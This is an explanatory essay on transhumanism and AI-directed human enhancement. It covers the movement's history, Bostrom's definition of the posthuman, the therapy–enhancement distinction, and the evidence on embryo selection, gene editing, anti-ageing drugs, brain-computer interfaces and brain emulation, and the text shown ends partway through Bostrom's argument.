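# Transhumanism and the risks of AI-directed human enhancement

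## What transhumanism proposes and where it draws the human limit

Transhumanism is the view that humans may, and should, use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Its supporters want people to stay healthy for much longer, think and remember better, and suffer less. They discuss methods including drugs, genetic engineering, implants, links between brains and computers, and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these methods exist, but others they discuss, such as transferring a human mind to a computer, remain speculative. Bioconservatism is the opposing view that people should not use technology to alter human nature, or should do so only within strict limits.

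Much of the debate concerns what adults may do to themselves and what parents may choose for their children. AI widens it because a capable system could change people without their consent. It could shape what they want, enhance them, make enhancement necessary to keep up, or replace them.

### From Haldane to the Transhumanist Declaration

In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, an essay on the benefits of controlling human genetics. He expected a society that used genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter, and in which artificial wombs were commonplace. He also expected people to react with disgust at first, writing that to them "every biological invention is a perversion". The essay became a bestseller, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces a chain of futurist writing back to it. The philosopher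 Nick Bostrom helped to found the movement's main organisation, so this is a participant's history. Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane in 1924 that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal added space colonies, bionic implants and mental improvement through psychology and social science to Haldane's ideas.

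Governments were already trying to improve humanity by force. Under eugenics laws, American authorities sterilised some 64,000 people against their will between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazis murdered millions in their own programme. These crimes discredited central plans to improve humans and help explain why later transhumanists so strongly emphasise individual choice.

The biologist Julian Huxley, first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reports that in February 1951 Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future under the heading "Transhumanism". He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a 1957 essay. He may not have invented the word. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) relays a suggestion that Huxley had read it in the work of the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall,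 who was writing in 1940. The same article corrects a false date of 1927 that had spread through the scholarly literature, including the original journal version of Bostrom's history.

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, arrived at the term independently and built a philosophy on it. His 1990 definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers philosophies of life that seek, through science and technology, "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" past its human form and limits. Huxley wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas More expects people to become "something no longer accurately described as human".

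In early 1998 Bostrom and the British thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. That March Bostrom circulated a seven-point draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), and twelve days later it had become the Transhumanist Declaration. Humanity+ credits *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) to 22 people, and its board adopted a rewritten text in March 2009. The draft defended a moral right "for those who so wish" to extend their mental and physical capacities and to improve their control over nature. A later version replaced "nature" with "their own lives" and explicitly named reproductive capacities, but in every version the right belongs to people who want the change. The 2009 text is more cautious. It no longer opens with the forecast that technology will radically change humanity, it makes the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority,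 and it favours "wide personal choice".

Bostrom also revised his one-line definition of transhumanism when he announced the document in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). He had been telling people that humans "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limits. In the new version, he predicted that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and judged it good to use rational methods to overcome those limits. Many bioconservatives accept the prediction but reject the judgment. Bostrom observes in his history that they worry more about the technology succeeding than about it failing.

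### Three strands of the movement

Transhumanists do not all share the same politics. Extropianism, More's version of transhumanism, was libertarian at first. Its principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements emerge from free individuals without central direction. More later replaced spontaneous order with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control and favours spreading power and responsibility widely.

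The sociologist James Hughes set out a democratic version of transhumanism in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hughes also wants individuals to control their own bodies, but he gives government a much larger role. He argues that regulators should make sure enhancements are safe, and that public policy should bring them to everyone who wants them, including people who could not pay. The two wings have fought over the movement's institutions. According to Critical Posthumanism, an online reference site sceptical of transhumanism, Hughes complained that by 2009 a libertarian leadership had largely pushed progressives out of Humanity+.

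In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce proposes to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, with drugs at first and perhaps genetic engineering later. Redesigned creatures would feel no pain, but "gradients of bliss" would still motivate them, because a bad outcome would feel less wonderful than a good one. This programme fits awkwardly with the emphasis on choice in the other two strands, since animals cannot agree to a redesign of their feelings.

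### What counts as posthuman

The most widely useful definition of a posthuman comes from Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A capacity is posthuman if it is general and central to life, and if it greatly exceeds the maximum that any current human being could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three capacities of this kind and says that there may be others:

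- *Healthspan*: the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body.
- *Cognition*: memory, reasoning and attention, together with special faculties such as the ability to understand music, humour or mathematics.
- *Emotion*: the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122, outlived everyone else on record but was not posthuman. The relevant measure is healthspan, and Bostrom points out that although Calment stayed in relatively fair health until near her death, she had clearly declined since her twenties. She also reached 122 without radical new technology, so her life helps show where the human maximum lies.

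If a drug had kept Calment as vigorous at 122 as she was at 25, she would have been posthuman in healthspan, even with an ordinary memory and temper. Bostrom takes 70 as an age to which some people already remain healthy and productive, and fifty more years would surely count as greatly exceeding that. If the drug had kept her fully vigorous only to 85, the definition would give no clear answer, because "greatly" has no threshold.

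Emotion is a harder criterion to apply than healthspan, which can be measured in years, because people disagree about which emotional characters are better. Bostrom concedes the difficulty. He describes a posthuman emotional capacity as one "much more excellent" than any human could now achieve unaided, so whether a capacity qualifies depends partly on values.

The definition leaves open whether a posthuman would still be human, which Bostrom thinks depends on how broadly one uses the word "human". It could cover a newly created being as well as an altered person, since it does not require human ancestry. It also leaves open whether a posthuman life goes well. Bostrom argues separately that becoming posthuman could be good for most people, but grants that some posthuman lives would be horrible.

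Bostrom uses the related word "transhuman" for moderately enhanced people, whose capacities lie between those of unaugmented humans and full posthumans. An earlier futurist, F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, counted plastic surgery, a globetrotting lifestyle and the rejection of traditional family values among the signs of being transhuman. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom objects that nobody explained why plastic surgery and frequent flying should bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

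### Therapy and enhancement

Therapy restores a capacity that illness or injury has reduced. Enhancement raises a capacity beyond health or the normal range, and radical enhancement raises it far beyond what any human now has. A new hip for someone disabled by arthritis is therapy, while a pill that let a healthy student memorise a textbook in one reading would be enhancement. The distinction is harder to draw for cases between these.

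Vaccinating a healthy child against measles gives the child a new capacity to fight off the virus rather than restoring a lost one, so on the definition above it looks like enhancement. Doctors nevertheless treat vaccination as ordinary medicine, because its purpose is to keep the child well. One could widen "therapy" to include prevention, but the wider definition would cover much else, including a drug that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia by slowing ageing. Most people in this debate regard a large extension of the human lifespan as a leading example of enhancement.

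Eyeglasses raise a different problem, the choice of baseline. Glasses that give a short-sighted 20-year-old standard vision seem to be therapy, even though they do not change the eyes themselves. Reading glasses at 60 are harder to classify, because nearly everyone of that age has lost some close focus. Compared with other 60-year-olds, the wearer has gained an above-normal ability, but compared with young adults or her younger self, she has only recovered a lost one. An optician might also use the same kind of lens to sharpen the sight of a customer who already sees as well as the standard chart requires, which would be enhancement by almost any measure.

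The blurred boundary between therapy and enhancement matters more to bioconservatives than to transhumanists. Bioconservatives tend to accept medicine but oppose many uses of it that go beyond therapy, so they need to know where therapy stops. Transhumanists would permit both, so they can leave the question open. Some cases are clear even though reading glasses are hard to classify. Bostrom imagines a person who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday, which would go beyond therapy on any plausible baseline.

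### Two readings of the "human barrier"

"Human barrier" is an informal term for the supposed line between human and posthuman. It has no agreed definition and can mean two quite different things.

The human limit can mean the highest level that human capacities reach unaided. Where that level lies is a question of fact, and transhumanists see it as something to surpass. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) presents the movement as rejecting the assumption that the human condition is "at root a constant".

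The human limit can also mean a moral line, which people ought not to cross even if they can. Bioconservatives disagree about where this line lies. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi would draw it at inheritable genetic modification, which they want the law to treat as a crime against humanity. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama is concerned with "Factor X", his name for whatever shared human quality grounds equal dignity and rights.

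Altering inheritable genes and exceeding the human range of capacities are separate issues. Parents who had a doctor remove a disease gene from an embryo would violate the rule that Annas and colleagues propose against inheritable changes, yet their child would have no capacity beyond the human range. An adult who took a drug and stayed young for two centuries would far exceed that range without altering any inheritable gene. An argument that people can exceed the human range therefore doesn't settle whether they should, and a moral objection to one technique may not apply to another with the same result.

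### The claim that humans are already posthuman

Some writers hold that people crossed the line between human and post-human long ago. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, an essay in *Noema*, Nathan Gardels (2026) takes this claim from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. Hayles argues that the human being of Enlightenment thought, a self-contained individual with a rational free will, never existed. People depend on the bacteria in their gut and, increasingly, on "computational media", the chips, routers and devices that control flows of information. If these failed, Gardels writes, advanced societies could not transport food, fly aircraft or run a stock market. Decisions already emerge from networks of people and machines, which Hayles calls "cognitive assemblages". In *The end of being human*, Hayles adds that computational media differ from older tools because they have cognitive abilities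 of their own and can take in information, interpret it and act on it.

This is good evidence of dependence, but it does not show that anyone has become posthuman in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom notes that Hayles uses a completely different concept. A driver who cannot find the way home without satellite navigation has become dependent, and perhaps lost a skill, without gaining a radically better memory or a longer healthy life. The two accounts could conflict over whether abilities that exist only in a person and a machine together belong to the person. If such abilities do belong to the person, some people with powerful AI assistants may be approaching posthuman cognition. Hayles's own statements are also more guarded than Gardels's title. In an interview with the podcast Love & Philosophy, she calls the title of her book *How We Became Posthuman* ironic and the idea that everyone had already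 become posthuman "a gross simplification".

Hayles belongs to critical posthumanism, a field in the humanities that transhumanism resembles mainly in name. Critical posthumanists question the concept of "the human", especially as an autonomous, rational individual separate from nature and machines. Transhumanists, whether libertarian, democratic or devoted to abolishing suffering, propose to change actual bodies and minds, and most of them keep the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress. According to the Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some analysts therefore describe transhumanism as "humanism on steroids". Hayles disagrees sharply with transhumanists about uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer. Critical posthumanists also raise a political objection. In transhumanist writing, "humanity" both does the enhancing and is enhanced, and the Critical Posthumanism site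 raises the question of whose version of enhancement would prevail, and in whose interest.

### Consent, superintelligence and alignment

The standard rule in medicine is that changing a person requires their informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands the procedure and its risks. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code (1947) and the Declaration of Helsinki (1964) made consent central to the ethics of research on human subjects. Each condition for consent can fail separately. A prisoner may understand a procedure without being free to refuse it, and a well-informed patient may be too ill to decide.

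Hypothetical consent, which is weaker than actual consent, is the agreement a person would give under better conditions, such as fuller knowledge, but has not given. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on something like it. Transhumanists do not always require actual consent from the person affected, either. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* describes them as wanting parents to decide, in most cases, which enhancements a future child receives.

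A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that one might arrive quickly because designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Transhumanists disagree about how suddenly this would happen. Many have hoped that a superintelligence would transform the human condition for the better, and several, including Bostrom, have also ranked it among the gravest threats to human survival.

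Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or value. An aligned system could still alter people who had no say in its goals, if its owner wanted it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the problem, argued that simple rules like Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics" would have deadly unintended consequences. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should instead work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect, and take its goals from that. Under this proposal, which became known as coherent extrapolated volition, a machine would act for humanity based on decisions that no one had yet made.

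## The technologies for exceeding human limits and AI's part in them

Nobody is yet posthuman by Bostrom's definition, and most of the technologies that might change this began as medicine. Fertility clinics developed embryo testing to avoid inherited disease, and surgeons put electrodes into the brain to help paralysed people communicate. AI contributes mainly as a research tool, by finding patterns in genomes, brain recordings and microscope images that people could not find by hand. AI assistants also offer a way to exceed human limits without changing the body.

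### Embryo selection

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA, and transfer the embryo the parents prefer. Clinics have long done this to avoid disorders caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Height and intelligence are harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants affect them, each very slightly. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their measured traits to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. They can then calculate an embryo's polygenic score for that trait by adding up its variants, each weighted by its estimated effect.

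The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of the variation between people that the score accounts for. For a couple with n embryos, the expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over the average one is:

expected gain = E[max of n] × SD × √(R²/2)

E[max of n] is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.16 for five. SD is the trait's standard deviation in the population, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is halved because siblings share parents, so their scores have half the variance of unrelated people's scores.

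With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points, compared with about 4 for five embryos. Each extra embryo adds less, and even 1,000 would only about double the gain from ten. A better score helps more, since quadrupling R² doubles the gain.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known optimistic estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and found that picking the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put the gain at about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, a more typical number of embryos for one IVF cycle. They paired 919 young Greek men at random as if they were couples, simulated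 embryos from their genomes, and scored each embryo with the best published data.

Almost all of the gap between the two estimates comes from R². Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5 and in effect means a score that captures everything genes contribute. The score that Karavani and colleagues tested had an R² of 0.043, which reduces the estimate from 11.5 points to 3.4 in the same formula. Even with their higher estimate, Shulman and Bostrom predicted in their abstract, which MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reproduces, that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

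Even the lower estimate overstates what a real couple could expect to gain. Scores predict less well within families than across the population, partly because they also reflect differences between the homes children grow up in. They are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. Many embryos are unusable because they have the wrong number of chromosomes, about 35% when the mother is 35 and 60% when she is 40. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant. Parents who select for several traits at once gain less on each. With four unrelated traits of equal weight, the gain on each is half what it would be if parents selected for that trait alone.

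The average gain from selecting embryos is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues modelled a favourable case with ten embryos, average parents and a genetic score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child would have a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection, and about a 25% chance of an IQ below the population average. They also tested height scores on 28 large families whose children had already grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 that child was shorter than the family's average. Selection can also have unwanted effects, because some variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia.

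Companies now sell this service despite those limits. The US public radio report *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes three of them. Orchid Health estimates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. By May 2026 the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born from screened embryos.

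Herasight and Nucleus make larger claims about intelligence than the 2019 estimate. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the value of Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 IQ points. With ten embryos, that would require an R² between about 0.14 and 0.30. This is possible in principle, since the online analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper bound at 9 points from ten embryos for scores based on common genetic variants. Nucleus instead advertises the difference among embryos, which its model projects to be 14.3 points for ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the lowest and the highest, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average.

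Buyers of embryo screening have reason to be careful. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the scores too unreliable for embryos, while the companies say they have validated them carefully. Independent evidence on disease is also modest. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, compared choosing embryos by score with choosing them by ordinary quality grading. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health.

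AI's part in embryo selection is mostly statistical. Machine-learning methods can calculate a more accurate score from the same genetic data, and Orchid marketed its service as AI-assisted in 2023, according to *The new frontier in assisted reproduction*. But no algorithm can raise R² above the share of variation that genes account for, or increase the number of embryos a couple has to choose from.

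Iterated embryo selection could remove the shortage of embryos. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take six months or less instead of a human generation, so the gains could accumulate far beyond the normal range. The resulting children would be less closely related to their intended parents, and inbreeding would be a danger unless many donors contributed. The method depends on making healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells, which scientists have done with mouse cells but not with human ones. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells by a different method and fertilised them, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

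### Germline editing

Selection is limited to the embryos a couple produces. Germline editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, and the resulting person's children could inherit the change. The most common tool is CRISPR, in which a short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can disable a gene.

The only known gene-edited children came from experiments by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child was born in 2019. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV depend on to enter cells. Some people inherit two broken copies and strongly resist infection. But his edits did not reproduce their mutation, and one twin kept a working copy. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had safe ways to prevent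 him from passing it on. The embryos were healthy, so editing them was an attempt at enhancement, in the strict sense that also covers vaccination. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Editing an embryo safely is hard. The editing enzyme can cut off-target, at a place in the genome that resembles the intended one, and might damage a gene that protects against cancer. If the enzyme is still working after the first cell division, the embryo can also become a mosaic, with different edits in different cells. Testing cannot rule this out, because a clinic can remove only a few cells and those may not match the rest. Cutting at the right place is also risky. When scientists at Columbia University cut a gene linked to blindness in human embryos, about half of the breaks went unrepaired, and cells then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors change single letters without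 cutting both strands of DNA, which reduces this danger but does not eliminate off-target changes or mosaicism.

Gene editing works better in people who have already been born than in embryos. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for his rare mutation. It altered cells in his liver, so he should not pass on the change, and his doctors could give further doses and watch the effect. Doctors get one chance with an embryo, and a mistake may affect every cell and every descendant.

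At least two American companies formed in 2025 want to make embryo editing safe enough to use. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded the other, Manhattan Genomics. Both companies say they aim to prevent serious disease, and neither had announced a pregnancy when it launched. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create gene-edited babies. In 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

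Editing for intelligence would face a further obstacle that selection avoids, because an editor has to change the variants that actually cause the effect, while a polygenic score works even if its variants merely tend to occur near them. AI could help find the causal variants. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts from a DNA sequence how changing a single letter would affect the activity of genes. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, reports that the company released a newer gene-prediction model in November 2026. Such predictions concern molecules and cells, and predicting how an edit would affect a child's mind is much harder. Embryo editing could also have consequences beyond the edited child, and D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, considers its effects on the species unclear.

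### Slowing ageing

Treating disease can raise average life expectancy without extending the maximum human lifespan. A drug that prevents heart attacks raises the average because fewer people die at 60, but the survivors still age at the usual rate, and the oldest may die no later than before. A treatment that slowed ageing itself would delay many diseases together and could let people live beyond the 122 years that Jeanne Calment reached. Many human trials have shown that treatments can reduce disease, but nobody has yet shown that a treatment can slow ageing in humans.

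The strongest candidates for extending human life come from animal research. Rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of mice even when they start taking it late in life. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, 114 healthy adults completed 48 weeks of low-dose rapamycin or a placebo. The drug appeared fairly safe, but it did not significantly reduce deep abdominal fat, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue, but the results fall far short of showing that rapamycin lengthens human life.

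The evidence in humans is somewhat better for eating less. In the two-year CALERIE trial, researchers asked healthy adults to cut their calories by a quarter, and they managed about half that. Their pace of ageing slowed by 2 to 3%, according to a measure based on chemical marks on DNA in their blood. Such measures are one of AI's main contributions to the field. Researchers train a statistical model to predict age, decline or death from thousands of these marks, so a trial can report a result within years. But a treatment could change the marks without changing how long people live, and checking this would take decades.

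Partial reprogramming is a more ambitious approach. It switches on a few genes that are normally active in embryos, long enough for cells to regain some youthful features but not long enough for them to lose their cell type. Going too far can cause tumours. In January 2026 the FDA allowed the company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in people with diseases of the optic nerve. Success would show that the method is safe in the eye and perhaps that it improves sight, which would be therapy rather than enhancement. AI has also helped with the underlying biology. OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences used a specialised language model to redesign two of the reprogramming proteins, and in 2025 they reported that the new versions raised markers of reprogramming in laboratory cells more than fiftyfold.

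Regulation adds to the delay. The FDA approves drugs for particular diseases and does not classify ageing as a disease. Researchers designed a trial called TAME to get around this by testing whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several age-related diseases at once in about 3,000 older people. They proposed it around 2015 and spent the following decade seeking funding, partly because no company can expect large profits from a drug whose patent has expired.

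### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface connects a person's brain to a machine. Electrodes read from the brain by detecting the electrical activity of neurons while the patient tries to move or speak. A machine-learning program called a decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which intention and turns them into cursor movements or words. A device can also write to the brain by stimulating neurons with small currents. Cochlear implants have long done something similar by stimulating the hearing nerve.

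Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. It had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, reached 8 bits per second at selecting targets on a screen in 2024. Most of the threads in his brain had slipped out of place by then, and the company had to adjust the decoder to recover the lost performance. Choosing correctly among eight equally likely options conveys three bits, so 8 bits per second equals between two and three such choices a second. Neuralink's own engineers managed about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse.

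Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading its device through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the motor area. Ten people had received it by 2025, and a US trial with six of them found no device-related deaths or lasting disabilities over a year. The signal is weaker, since 16 electrodes inside a blood vessel pick up much less than 1,000 electrodes in the brain do. Patients mainly use the device to make simple selections. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and no patients. It hopes to exchange information with neurons through ultrasound and engineered molecules, without placing electrodes in brain tissue.

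The most impressive results so far restore speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease could produce about 32 words a minute with up to 97.5% accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A neural network predicted the speech sounds he was trying to make, and a language model turned these predictions into likely sentences. People usually speak at around 160 words a minute, so this result is still well short of exceeding human limits.

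Sending signals into the brain is less advanced than reading them. A paralysed man in Pittsburgh controlled a robotic arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch through it. Research on memory has come closer to enhancement. In 2018 a team at Wake Forest School of Medicine worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, for medical reasons. The team recorded the patterns of activity that accompanied successful recall and played them back, which improved the patients' short-term memory by about 35%. But these people had impaired brains, and nobody knows whether a healthy person would benefit.

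Some implants already restore a normal function by giving the patient an ability that people normally lack. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a survey of AI and enhancement, suggests the term "therapeutic enhancement" for such interventions. For example, a paralysed person can use a computer again by moving the cursor with their thoughts, which a healthy person cannot do. The patient would be enhanced by this definition, but not yet better at using a computer than someone with working hands. A healthy person who got the implant would therefore risk infection, bleeding and brain damage for a device that performs about as well as a mouse.

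### Brain emulation

Emulation would copy a brain rather than improve it. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and the connections between them, build a computer model of how each part behaves, and run the model. Current scanning methods destroy the tissue, because scientists cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. If emulation worked, the resulting mind could in principle run faster than a biological one and make copies of itself, but it might not be the same person as the original.

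The largest complete brain maps published by the end of 2025 were of the adult fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium's 2024 map of a female fly's brain contains about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many. Scientists at Harvard and Google have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Mapping a whole human brain at the same resolution would produce more than a million times as much data.

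AI has made mapping on this scale possible. Neural networks trace each neuron through thousands of images, which would take people far too long. The networks still make mistakes, and correcting the fly map took an estimated 33 years of human work. Better AI could eliminate much of this work, so scanning may advance faster than past progress suggests.

Modelling is probably harder to speed up in the same way. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much about how strongly they affect one another, how learning changes this, and which chemicals are altering the whole circuit. In 1986 scientists published a near-complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, but they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. Work on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024 researchers used its wiring to build a simple simulation that treated all its neurons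 as the same kind of basic unit, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But those are fixed reflexes, and an emulated person would also need the memories and habits that distinguish one human from another.

### Enhancing a person and extending what they can do

AI assistants are the only one of these technologies that very large numbers of healthy people already use. They can help someone write software in an unfamiliar language or understand a medical paper, but it is debatable whether this enhances the person. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools by whether a person's own functioning changes. A calculator helps people get the right answer to a long multiplication, but it does the mathematics for them and leaves them no better at it. Erler and Müller's broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers enhancements as well as tools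 that improve people's decisions or mental performance without changing their abilities.

Experiments with AI show why the distinction is useful. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without it, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, improved even more in practice and did no worse on the exam. The standard chatbot had extended what students could do while they used it, but left them slightly less able on their own.

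Experienced professionals may also lose skills. In a Polish study, after doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Erler and Müller call this danger "mental atrophy" and do not think it always matters. A man who wants a secure retirement but has no interest in finance can reasonably leave his investments to an adviser, human or artificial, and stay bad at investing. They find it more worrying if he hands over his serious moral decisions and can only repeat the machine's reasons for them.

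The extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped to develop, challenges the distinction. On this view, an external object can be part of a person's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult, and trusted more or less automatically. An assistant that someone carries everywhere and always believes might qualify, and its reasoning would then count as theirs. Erler and Müller point out that this reply depends on a controversial theory. The reply also has the odd consequence that an assistant is more likely to count as part of a person's mind the less they question it.

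An implant would enhance a user's thinking if it changed how well they remembered, understood or reasoned, as the memory experiments attempted to do. An implant that sent questions to a chatbot and played the answers through the hearing nerve would give the user the same help as a phone, but more discreetly. Much of what people imagine when they talk about merging with AI is more like the chatbot implant than the memory implant.

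### Would the brain be the slow part?

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued that a biological brain would be the slow part of any human-machine hybrid. This is an objection to the idea that humans must merge with AI to keep up with it, because if every important step has to pass through the brain, a faster machine is of limited use and an AI working without a human would outpace the hybrid.

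The numbers support roon's view. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips carry out billions of operations a second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on the world at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game, even though their senses take in around a billion bits per second. If this estimate is right, the main limit is in the brain's processing. A better implant could then help a paralysed person reach the normal rate, as Arbaugh nearly did, without helping a healthy person go much beyond it.

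Keeping a person involved in a task limits how much AI can speed it up. If a person must do six minutes of an hour-long task, the pair can work at most ten times as fast as before, even if a machine finishes the rest instantly. An AI that does the whole task doesn't have this limit. In chess, teams of humans and computers could beat the best programs in the mid-2000s, but engines have since become so strong that a human partner is more likely to make their play worse.

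Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts a similar argument into a formal model. Call the brain's processing capacity Φ_H and the capacity that a machine adds ΔΦ′. The total, Φ_H + ΔΦ′, can grow without limit as the machine improves. Decisions that are truly the user's own are different, because Kitamura assumes that the brain must carry out the steps that make them so. Their capacity depends on Φ_H and on the flow of information between brain and machine, I_flow. The brain has to handle that flow, so I_flow cannot exceed Φ_H. If g is the function that combines the two, then:

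capacity for the user's own decisions = g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H)

The machine's capacity does not appear on the right-hand side, so improving the machine cannot raise the limit. This makes the objection precise but adds little evidence for it, since the result follows almost directly from the two assumptions. Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis would reject the first assumption and count some of the machine's processing as the user's own.

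As a solution, Kitamura proposes enlarging the biological part with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Larger organoids, however, might threaten the user's sense of identity. Nobody has enhanced a person this way. More tissue might let a brain handle more at once, but its neurons would still fire at biological speed, so a hybrid with organoids could remain far slower than an AI.

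The objection is weaker when the human does not need to take part in every step. The head of a large organisation makes a few decisions a day and relies on thousands of people to carry them out, and 10 bits per second is enough to choose between two plans. A person could direct very fast machines this way, provided someone or something trustworthy had prepared the options. Speed would then matter less than whether the person understood the choice. But under Erler and Müller's distinction, this arrangement is assistance rather than enhancement, and it requires no implant.

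The objection also does not show that enhancement is pointless. Someone who stayed healthy for 150 years, or remembered everything they read, would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition even if an AI could outthink them. Only emulation would remove the biological brain altogether, and it is the technology furthest from working in humans.

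## The argument for enhancement and the test for status quo bias

Even if all these technologies worked safely, people would need a reason to want them. Bostrom offered one in the 2008 essay that defined the posthuman. He set aside feasibility, cost, medical risk and social effects, and considered only whether a posthuman life could be good for the person living it.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

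His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People already value staying healthy, understanding more and feeling more deeply, and they work hard to do so.
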